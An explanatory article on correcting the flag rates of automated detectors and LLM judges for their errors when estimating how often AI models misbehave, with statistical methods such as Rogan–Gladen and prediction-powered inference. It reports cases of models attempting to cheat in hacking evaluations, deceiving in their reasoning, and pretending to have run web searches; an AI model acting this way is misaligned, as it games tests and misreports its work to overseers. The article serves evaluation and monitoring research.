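# Reporting how often an AI model shows a behaviour when the detector makes errors

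## What a detector's flag rate measures

People who evaluate AI models often want to know how frequently a model does something it should not, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a test. Reading thousands of outputs by hand takes too long, so evaluators usually run an automated detector and count the outputs it flags. The detector misses some outputs that show the behaviour and flags some that do not, so the share of outputs it flags generally differs from the share that show the behaviour. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and AI evaluators have borrowed many of their methods.

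In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises in which they had to find a secret string inside a simulated environment without breaking stated rules. AISI then used a language model as a monitor to read the record of each attempt and flag those in which the tested model had tried to cheat. The Decoder's news report on the study, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, says OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, but that figure is how often the monitor flagged cheating. AISI had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and had estimated how many cases it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but its post gives no figure for either kind of error. AISI asks readers to treat the results as "lower-bound estimates"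 because the monitor may have missed some cases, but the flag rate is below the true rate only if the misses outnumber the false alarms.

### Terms

Evaluators need a written definition of a behaviour before they can count it. AISI counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they work, and this choice can decide the result. When CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran models on one set of hacking challenges, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string. No guess succeeded, so an evaluator who counted only successful guesses would have reported zero.

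A detector is whatever labels an output as showing the behaviour or not. It can be a prompted language model, a trained classifier, a rule or a software test. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI describes a detector in which several language models read each transcript against a rubric, and each gives a confidence from 1 to 10 for any cheating it finds. CAISI reports a detection where the average is 5 or more. The cut-off is part of the detector, so raising it to 8 would create a different detector with different error rates.

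Prevalence, written θ, is the true share of outputs in a stated population that show the behaviour. The choice of population can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), 17.8% of the model's outputs failed the harassment check on a set of deliberately difficult prompts, while OpenAI estimated the rate in ordinary traffic at about 0.056% of conversation turns. Both figures rest on automated labels. The unit of counting matters too. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues estimate how much rule-breaking content Pinterest users see. They weight each item by its views, so one widely seen post can count for more than a thousand obscure ones.

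The flag rate, p, is the share of outputs that the detector flags. Two numbers describe the detector's errors. Sensitivity (Se), also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share flagged among outputs with the behaviour. Specificity (Sp) is the share left unflagged among outputs without the behaviour, so 1 − Sp is the false-positive rate. J = Se + Sp − 1 measures how well the detector separates the two kinds of output. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags both kinds equally often.

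Evaluators measure sensitivity and specificity on a validation set (some papers call it a calibration set), a collection of outputs with trusted labels, usually from people. These labels can still be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 75% agreement between an automated fact-checker and human reviewers. When OpenAI staff examined the disagreements, they judged that the fact-checker tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did.

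The running example is an invented evaluation of 10,000 outputs. The detector flagged 300 of them, so the flag rate p is 3%. In validation, it flagged 90 of 100 outputs with the behaviour and 10 of 1,000 without it. Its sensitivity (Se) is therefore 90%, its specificity (Sp) is 99%, and J = Se + Sp − 1 = 0.89.

### From prevalence to flag rate

Outputs with the behaviour make up a share θ of the total, and the detector flags a fraction Se of them. Outputs without it make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. The flag rate to expect is the sum:

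p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. It also writes the equation as a straight line, which in the notation used here is p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ. When prevalence is 0, the flag rate equals the false-positive rate, so a detector with a specificity of 99% will flag about 100 of 10,000 outputs from a model that never shows the behaviour. The flag rate rises by J for each unit of prevalence. If J is 0, the flag rate is the same at every prevalence and so gives no information about it. Lee and colleagues give the extreme example of a grader that marks every answer correct, which produces a score of 100% however bad the answers are.

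Solving the line for θ, which is the standard correction, puts prevalence in the running example at about 2.25%. These are the expected counts, rounded so that the rows and columns add up:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the behaviour | 202 | 23 | 225 |
| Without the behaviour | 98 | 9,677 | 9,775 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Almost a third of the flags are wrong, even though the detector is right about 99% of the outputs without the behaviour. Those outputs outnumber the ones with the behaviour by more than forty to one, so even a 1% error rate produces many false flags.

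The flag rate overstates prevalence here by 75 outputs, which is the 98 false flags less the 23 misses. Whether it overstates or understates always depends on which of these counts is larger. They are equal when (1 − Sp)(1 − θ) = (1 − Se)θ, that is, at a prevalence of

θ = (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp)

In the running example, this crossing point is 0.01/0.11, or about 9.1%. The flag rate overstates true rates below that point and understates true rates above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader with the same 90% sensitivity but only 70% specificity, for which the crossing point is 75%.

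Only a perfect detector has a flag rate equal to prevalence across the whole range, and no perfect detector is available. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work in which language-model judges stayed inaccurate after prompt optimisation and after fine-tuning on human labels. An imperfect detector's flag rate can still match prevalence at the crossing point, and the validation set in the running example happens to be there. Of its 1,100 outputs, 100 have the behaviour. The detector missed 10 of those and wrongly flagged 10 others, so it flagged exactly 100. An evaluator who compared only the totals would conclude that the flag rate needed no correction.

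When a behaviour is rare, false positives distort the flag rate more than misses do. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. If the detector's sensitivity is 90%, the flag rate is then about 0.19%, which is 90% too high. A detector with that sensitivity misses a tenth of the true cases at any prevalence, whereas false positives can outnumber the true cases many times over. Pinterest's team therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set minimum.

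AISI's flag rate of 14.1% could lie on either side of its monitor's crossing point. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of cheating attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The true rate would then be about 16.6%, and it would be correct to call the flag rate a "lower bound". If the monitor caught 90% but wrongly flagged 5%, the true rate would be about 10.7%, which is below the flag rate. Both sets of error rates are invented, but nothing in the post rules out either. CAISI avoided this problem for successful cheating by having people validate each instance it reported. If the reviewers were right, this removed the false flags, so the confirmed count is a minimum for the transcripts CAISI searched.

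### Splitting prevalence by what the detector did

Prevalence can also be split according to the detector's verdict. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that do show the behaviour, which in the running example is 202 of 300, or 67%. The miss rate among unflagged outputs is the share of unflagged outputs that show it: 23 of 9,700, or 0.23%. Every output with the behaviour is in one pile or the other, so

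θ = p·precision + (1 − p)·(miss rate among unflagged outputs)

With the example's numbers, 0.03 × 0.674 + 0.97 × 0.0023 again gives 2.25%. This version is useful when evaluators can have people read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged outputs under test, because they then don't need to know the detector's sensitivity or specificity.

It goes wrong when the precision comes from a different mix of outputs. Sensitivity concerns only outputs with the behaviour and specificity only outputs without it, so adding more of one kind changes neither, as long as the new outputs are no harder or easier to classify. Precision depends on how many there are of each. The same detector, with Se = 90% and Sp = 99% throughout, gives:

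| Prevalence | Flag rate | Precision | Miss rate among unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01% |
| 2.25% | 3.0% | 67% | 0.23% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 99% | 9.2% |

On the validation set, where prevalence is 9.1%, precision is 90%, meaning that 90% of flagged outputs show the behaviour, and 1.0% of unflagged outputs also show it. An evaluator who applied these two rates to the 10,000 test outputs would estimate a prevalence of 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 3.7%. This is further from 2.25% than the uncorrected flag rate of 3%.

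Readers could make this mistake with the GPT-5 card, in which OpenAI describes a monitor that read the models' written reasoning in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an older model, and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI gives the monitor's precision as 81% and its recall as 84%, both measured on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations whose proportions the card does not state. Multiplying both flag rates by 81% would not reliably give the share of responses that were correctly flagged. If the monitor's error rates were the same for both models, the different flag rates imply different prevalences of deception, so its precision cannot have been 81% for both.

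The monitor's false-positive rate in validation depends on the missing proportions. If the dataset held 500 deceptive and 500 honest conversations, a recall of 84% would mean 420 correct flags, and a precision of 81% would imply about 98 false ones, a false-positive rate of nearly 20%. A monitor with that rate would flag close to a fifth of real traffic even if no response were deceptive, but this one flagged 2.1%. So either deceptive conversations were a much smaller part of the dataset (under about 10%, by the same arithmetic), or the monitor had a much lower false-positive rate on real traffic than in validation. Readers could tell which if OpenAI had published the validation false-positive rate alongside the recall.

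### Three sources of uncertainty

The calculations above treat 3%, 90% and 99% as exact. They are estimates, and they can be wrong for different reasons.

The flag rate is uncertain partly because the test covers a finite number of outputs. If the detector flags 300 of 10,000 outputs, another 10,000 from the same model would probably not produce exactly 300 flags. The usual 95% confidence interval for the flag rate runs from about 2.7% to 3.3%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true flag rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Testing more outputs narrows the interval.

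The validation set is also finite, and here that matters more. Ten false flags in 1,000 outputs are compatible with false-positive rates from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. At those rates, about 50 to 180 of the 300 flags on the test outputs could be wrong. Testing more outputs doesn't narrow this range. Lee and colleagues point out that when the test set grows without limit, the width of the interval for the corrected result depends only on the size of the validation set. A confidence interval can and should cover both kinds of sampling error, because an interval for the flag rate alone leaves out the larger one.

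Other doubts would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. The validation outputs may differ from the tested model's, or the trusted labels may be consistently wrong in some way. If the detector catches only half of the tested model's cases instead of 90%, the same 300 flags fit a prevalence of about 4.1% rather than 2.25%. Flagging 3% of ten million outputs would not show which figure is right. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says it suspected that its process for removing identifying details from conversations was causing false positives for fabricated facts, possibly to a different extent for GPT-5.5 and the model before it. Dobi and colleagues find that in many policy areas, labelling quality and shifts in content account for more of the day-to-day movement in their figures than sampling error does.

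*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies automated judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, includes a case in which the judge flagged no outputs. A judge with zero sensitivity could produce this result at any prevalence, and the paper concludes that a flag rate of zero cannot limit the true rate without independent human labels.

For doubts of this kind, the evaluator should report the lowest and highest prevalence consistent with the data and with stated assumptions. If the evaluator assumes only that sensitivity lies between 50% and 90%, and takes the other figures in the running example as exact, these bounds are 2.25% and 4.1%. Better evidence about sensitivity would narrow this range, but a larger test set would not.

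## Reporting the flag rate as it stands

In the running example, the simplest report is that the detector flagged 3.0% of outputs. This is true whatever the detector's sensitivity and specificity are, because it describes only what the detector did. A corrected estimate depends on error rates measured on other outputs, and if those rates are wrong for the model under test, the correction can move the estimate further from the truth. Anyone with the same detector and outputs can repeat the count and apply a correction later if better error rates become available. An evaluator who keeps the detector fixed can also track the flag rate from one model to the next without first working out how many flags are correct.

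The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) made the same choice during the COVID-19 pandemic. It took swabs from a random sample of households and published the percentage of people who would test positive. It did not publish prevalence, because that would have required accurate figures for the test's sensitivity and specificity. ONS did check how much the choice mattered. In one six-week period in 2020, 159 of 208,730 samples tested positive, so specificity was above 99.9% even if every positive was false. ONS then estimated prevalence twice, first assuming sensitivity between about 85% and 95%, and then assuming a deliberately pessimistic average of 60%. Both estimates were only slightly higher than the published rate.

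The two figures were close in percentage points. If a test catches 60% of infections and gives no false positives, a positive rate of 0.08%, as in those six weeks, means that about 0.13% of people are infected. The gap of about 0.05 percentage points hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether one person in a thousand or one in ten has the virus, but it is two-thirds of the published figure. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) agreed to publish both kinds of figure from a later survey, UKHSA's *Winter Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Study*. ONS would report the unadjusted positive rate, and UKHSA would report prevalence adjusted for the test's errors.

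### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI could forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took users' conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Each grader was a prompt given to GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model. Eleven categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly cover dishonest behaviour, such as inventing the output of a tool. After each release, the team ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates.

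The analysis covered about 1.3 million real conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 after its release, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample leaves out business accounts, use through OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

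Across 60 pairs of category and model, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would mean forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the graders later flag 10.

The correlation makes the method look better than it is, because some categories are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the observed rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and any forecast that puts the common categories high and the rare ones low will correlate well with them. The rates Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation. Using GPT-5.2's observed rates as the forecast instead would have given a correlation of about 0.87.

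The team had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than this simple forecast, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66, where researchers usually look for 0.05 or less). The simulation's forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. An earlier version of the analysis gave p = 0.20, but a typo in it put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was. The simulation's forecasts were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Evaluators cannot use this split before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change that much.

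The simulation did better at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which consists of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The comparison leaves out the dishonesty categories, because Challenging Prompts covers only disallowed content, and it counts only cases in which the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because neither model had produced any extremist content on it. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

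Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the team worked out the other nine after the fact. The team also made the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, because it improved the simulation in the meantime, but it made them before looking at the outcomes.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the graders later flagged 35.2, about 21 times as many. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast was for a fall when the flagged rate actually rose. To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the live product, and less from changes in what users asked. With a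 perfect copy of the live environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues accept that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Outsiders cannot repeat the count exactly, because the conversations are private. The team tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from 1.75 times with recent private data to 2.44 times. Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's written reasoning. The graders for dishonest behaviour read that reasoning, so running the same grader prompt without it is in effect using a different detector. When the team withheld the reasoning, the average error on the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, although the difference was not statistically significant.

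### The same graders on both sides

The study shows that OpenAI can often forecast what its graders will flag. Because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, the study cannot establish how many of the flagged replies contain misbehaviour. If a grader misses half the cases in both the simulated and the real replies, the forecast and observed rates will agree, but both will be too low.

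Suppose each of the 20 graders flagged replies at random, at its own fixed rate. With enough replies, the forecasts would match the outcomes almost perfectly in every category and the correlation would be close to 1, even though J would be 0 for every grader. Williams and colleagues are careful to describe their rates as outputs of fixed procedures that "have been validated but may be imperfect".

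The directional results are better evidence about the graders. Random flagging would get the direction right only about half the time, so 12 correct out of 13 suggests that the graders were responding to real differences between the models. Those differences might not be differences in misbehaviour, however. On the difficult prompts about hate in the GPT-5.5 system card, 86.8% of GPT-5.5's replies passed, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate disallowed content, and its policies allow such translation. If similar requests appeared in ordinary traffic, a simulation could correctly forecast the extra flags even though all of them would be false.

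ONS had evidence from outside the test that most of its positives were real. It reasoned that false positives would occur mostly among people without symptoms and would weaken the link between known risk factors and infection in that group. But the link was equally strong in people with and without symptoms. Evaluators of AI models can get more direct evidence by having people read a sample of the flagged replies.

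### Comparing two models

A fixed detector is most useful for comparisons, because part of its error cancels out. Call the models A and B, and suppose that the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity for both. Their flag rates are then

p_A = (1 − Sp) + J·θ_A

p_B = (1 − Sp) + J·θ_B

and subtracting one from the other gives

p_A − p_B = J(θ_A − θ_B)

The false-positive rate cancels when one flag rate is subtracted from the other. J lies between 0 and 1 for any detector that is better than chance, so the difference in flag rates has the same sign as the true difference and is never larger in size. Apart from sampling error, an evaluator who knows only that J is positive can tell which model shows the behaviour more often and treat the observed gap as a minimum for the true one.

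If the detector in the running example flags 389 of 10,000 outputs from a second model, that model's flag rate is 3.89%, compared with 3.00% for the first, a gap of 0.89 percentage points. With J = 0.89, the true rates are about 3.25% and 2.25%, so the real gap is one point. The 95% confidence interval for the observed gap runs from about 0.4 to 1.4 points and excludes zero. A weaker detector could miss the difference. If sensitivity were 31% instead of 90%, J would be 0.30 and the same one-point gap would appear as 0.3 points, which is less than the margin of sampling error.

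Ratios between flag rates are harder to interpret, because the false-positive rate does not cancel when one rate is divided by the other. The second model has 30% more flags than the first but shows the behaviour 44% more often. If false flags made up half of a model's original total, a doubling of the behaviour would multiply the flag rate by only about 1.5. Williams and colleagues used 1.5 as their cut-off for a large change, so some of the changes they classed as small may have been large.

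This comparison depends on the detector having the same error rates for both models. If the error rates differ, the model with the higher flag rate can be the one that shows the behaviour less often. The detector also has to stay the same, which takes some work when developers keep improving it. OpenAI had changed its graders since it first published GPT-5's scores on Challenging Prompts, so it had to recalculate those scores before comparing GPT-5 with later models.

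Flag rates can also change when neither the model nor the detector does. Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Because of this weekly variation, which may come partly from changes OpenAI made to its models' instructions, one week before a release and one week after it make a poor comparison.

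OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that it uses its simulated rates mainly to check whether a new model has become noticeably worse. Uncorrected rates work for this as long as the graders make similar errors on the old and new models.

### The flag rate in the running example

The flag rate of 3.0% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.3%. Reading this as a range for prevalence is misleading, because it excludes the 2.25% that the measured error rates imply. Testing more outputs makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the flag rate. With a million outputs and the same flag rate, it would run from 2.97% to 3.03%, making 2.25% seem even less plausible.

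The wording of the report therefore matters. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs "will not violate our harassment policy", which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. In the GPT-5.5 card, it wrote instead that 0.056% of turns "would be marked as potentially violating" the policy. Only the second wording describes what a grader measures. The four decimal places in the GPT-5.4 figure also suggest more precision than the forecast had. When Williams and colleagues later ran their harassment grader on GPT-5.4's real conversations, it flagged 63.4 replies per 100,000, about a third more than estimated.

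## Correcting the flag rate to a single estimate with an interval

An evaluator who has measured a detector's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flag rate to prevalence. Solving p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1)/J

The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate. In the running example, this subtraction removes 100 of the 300 flags, which is slightly too many because only outputs without the behaviour can be wrongly flagged. The remaining 200 also leave out the cases the detector missed. Dividing by J = 0.89 corrects both errors and gives about 225 outputs, or 2.25%.

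Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimate, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on disease screening. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) also cites a 1970 discussion of it by Levy and Kass. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lee and colleagues applied the formula unchanged to language-model judges and added advice on the interval and on how to allocate a labelling budget.

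### If the error rates were known exactly

Suppose for now that sensitivity is exactly 90% and specificity exactly 99%. Then only the flag rate is uncertain, and the evaluator can apply the same formula to both ends of its interval. The lower end, 2.67%, becomes 1.87%, and the upper end, 3.33%, becomes 2.62%. The evaluator would report 2.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9% to 2.6%.

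This interval is too narrow when the error rates come from a validation set of ordinary size. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) drew 1,000 combinations of prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and sample size, and simulated 1,000 data sets from each. Three of the intervals they tested treat the error rates as known, and all three contained the true prevalence far less often than the nominal 95%. The interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed allows for uncertain error rates, but it also contained the true prevalence well under 95% of the time, because it relies on a normal approximation.

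### Adding the uncertainty in the error rates

The estimate depends on three measured rates, and an error in any of them moves it. A small change in the flag rate moves the estimate by 1/J times as much. For specificity the multiplier is (1 − θ)/J, and for sensitivity it is −θ/J. Each rate is a simple proportion, so its sampling variance is the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the number of outputs behind it. The delta method, a standard approximation, multiplies each variance by the square of its multiplier and adds the results:

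Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of test outputs, m₀ the number of validation outputs without the behaviour, and m₁ the number with it. Adding the terms assumes that the test and validation sets are independent.

In the running example, n = 10,000, m₀ = 1,000 and m₁ = 100. The terms inside the brackets are:

| Source of uncertainty | Variance (millionths) | Share of total |
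|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 2.91 | 22.7% |
| Specificity | 9.46 | 73.8% |
| Sensitivity | 0.45 | 3.5% |
| Total | 12.82 | 100% |

Dividing the total by J² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.40 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it is 2.25% ± 0.79 points, or about 1.5% to 3.0%. This is roughly twice as wide as the interval calculated by treating the error rates as exact.

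Almost three quarters of the variance comes from the 1,000 validation outputs without the behaviour, although they outnumber those with it ten to one. Specificity applies to nearly 98% of the test outputs and sensitivity to only about 2%, so an error in specificity changes the estimate much more than an equal error in sensitivity. If the detector had wrongly flagged 11 of the 1,000 instead of 10, the estimate would fall from 2.25% to 2.14%. One more miss among the 100 outputs with the behaviour would raise it only to 2.27%.

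An evaluator can also use the variance formula to decide which data to collect more of. Another 1,000 validation outputs without the behaviour would narrow the margin from 0.79 to about 0.63 points. Another 100 with the behaviour would narrow it only to 0.78. Even an unlimited number of test outputs would leave it at 0.69.

### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

The plain interval works badly when a count is very small. If the detector had wrongly flagged none of the 1,000 validation outputs, its measured specificity would be 100% and the specificity term would be zero. The interval would then include no uncertainty about specificity, even though a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.2% would produce the same result more than one time in ten.

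Lang and Reiczigel published a remedy in a veterinary journal in 2014, and Lee and colleagues use it for language-model judges. The evaluator adds a few imaginary outputs to each count before doing the calculation, so that no measured rate is ever exactly 0% or 100%. For a 95% interval the steps are:

1. Add 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged outputs to the test set. The flag rate becomes 301.92/10,003.84, or 3.018%.
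2. Add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class in the validation set. Specificity becomes 991/1,002, or 98.90%, and sensitivity becomes 91/102, or 89.2%.
3. Put the adjusted rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula. J is now 0.881 and the adjusted estimate is 2.179%.
4. Move the centre of the interval by 2 × 1.96² × [θ·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀], using the adjusted rates and counts. Here this adds 0.008 points, so the centre is 2.187%.
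5. Put the adjusted rates and counts into the variance formula. The margin is 0.825 points.
6. Replace any limit below 0 with 0 and any limit above 100% with 100%.

The interval runs from 1.36% to 3.01%. The evaluator still reports 2.25% as the estimate, because the imaginary outputs are used only to calculate the interval. The adjustment makes little difference with counts of this size, but it matters more when the validation set is small. In simulations by Flor and colleagues, the Lang–Reiczigel interval contained the true prevalence about as often as it should.

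The validation data suggest that the flag rate of 3.0% overstates prevalence, but it is just below the upper limit of the interval, so the data don't rule out that the two are equal.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Lee and colleagues also work out how many validation labels to collect for each class when the total is fixed. The interval is close to its shortest when

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1)·√[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

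The evaluator doesn't know the error rates in advance, but can get rough values for the formula from a small pilot of, for example, ten outputs of each class.

For the running example, the rule gives a ratio of about 10.2, which would split 1,100 labels into 98 with the behaviour and 1,002 without it. The actual split of 100 and 1,000 is almost the same. An equal split of 550 each would widen the margin from 0.79 to 0.99 points.

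The rule is approximate because it assumes the detector is accurate enough for the flag rate to be close to prevalence. Minimising the variance directly gives a ratio of about 14, but using that ratio would shorten the interval by less than 1%. A rough pilot also has little effect on the interval. If the pilot found no false flags among ten outputs without the behaviour and one miss among ten with it, the rule would set the number of outputs with the behaviour at only 46, and the margin would still be 0.79 points.

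Outputs that show a rare behaviour are hard to find. At a prevalence of 2.25%, a person would have to read and label about 4,400 random outputs to find 100 that show it. Evaluators therefore usually have to produce such outputs on purpose or search for them, and these may be easier to detect than the ones a model produces in normal use.

### How the correction performed in tests

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They tested 21 true shares of correct answers from 0% to 100%, generating 10,000 evaluations for each, and every evaluation had 1,000 test answers and 200 validation labels. The usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true share, except at a few settings near the point where the two are expected to be equal. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every setting. Allocating the 200 labels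 by their rule gave shorter intervals than splitting them equally.

They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated the win rate of each of six models, which is the share of comparisons in which people preferred its answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. The team used a random tenth of the pairs to measure the judge's errors and the rest as the test set, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, depending on the model, but they were wide, with average lengths of 18 to 27 percentage points from end to end. Because the splits were random, the judge's error rates were also the same in both sets, apart from sampling error. An evaluator of a new model can't assume this.

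The method also works for detectors with more than two labels, such as one that separates attempted from successful cheating. The evaluator measures how often each true category receives each label, arranges these rates in a matrix and inverts it. In a simulation with six categories of review score, the judge put 312 of 1,000 items in a category that actually held 250, and the correction lowered the count to about 265. However, the corrected count varied about five times as much from run to run as the uncorrected one.

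An evaluator with a fixed number of human labels could instead use them all on random test outputs and ignore the detector. Lee and colleagues compared the variance of this approach with the variance of the corrected estimate, assuming the judge can grade unlimited outputs. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to give a lower variance than human labels alone, even at 50% prevalence, the most favourable case for the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

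### Prediction-powered inference

The main rival starts from the human labels and uses the detector to make them go further. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). People label a random sample of the outputs under test, and the detector labels both that sample and all the others. The evaluator then takes the flag rate on the large set and adds the difference between the two kinds of label on the small one:

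θ = p + (share with the behaviour in the sample − share flagged in the sample)

If people find the behaviour in 2% of the sample and the detector flags 2.8% of it, the evaluator subtracts 0.8 percentage points from the flag rate. The evaluator doesn't need to know the detector's sensitivity or specificity to do this.

A later version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the detector:

θ = share with the behaviour in the sample + λ·(p − share flagged in the sample)

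Setting λ to 0 leaves the detector out, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value depends on the sizes of the two sets and on how closely the detector's verdicts follow the human labels, so a poor detector gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, unless the detector is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ has a smaller variance still, and they showed that no method can improve on it without further assumptions. Their formulas apply to a variant of the running example in which the 1,100 validation outputs are a random sample from the same population as the 10,000 test outputs, so that about 25 of the 1,100 would show the behaviour.

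| Method | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.88 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.81 |
| PPI | ±0.73 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±0.59 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate does worse because it uses the human labels only to measure the detector's errors. In a random sample, the share of outputs that people label as showing the behaviour is also an estimate of prevalence, which the formula does not use.

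Ignoring the validation set's prevalence is an advantage in the running example, because that set is not a random sample, since 9.1% of it shows the behaviour. It contains as many false flags as misses, so PPI would make no correction and return the flag rate of 3.0%. PPI++, with λ calculated from the same set, would give about 4.2%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimate because it allows the validation set to have a different prevalence from the data being measured, as long as the detector's error rates are the same in both.

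Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which people labelled about 20, 100 or 200. Sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%, and prevalence from 10% to 90%. The 90% intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true value about 90% of the time, although the Rogan–Gladen intervals tended to be wider than necessary when there were few labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

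They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, on comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each pairing supplied the human labels. These are the results over 1,000 random splits:

| Method | Average length of 90% interval (percentage points) | How often it contained the human win rate |
|---|---|---|
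| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 | slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 | close to 90% |

A win rate can only lie between 0% and 100%, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals excluded almost nothing. But the judges were very weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. At a win rate near 50%, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points long. PPI++ therefore avoided most of the damage from a weak judge, but its intervals were no shorter than those the human labels alone could have given.

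Evaluators should use PPI++ when they can have people label a random sample of the tested model's outputs, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate when the labels come from somewhere else, such as a validation set built before the model existed.

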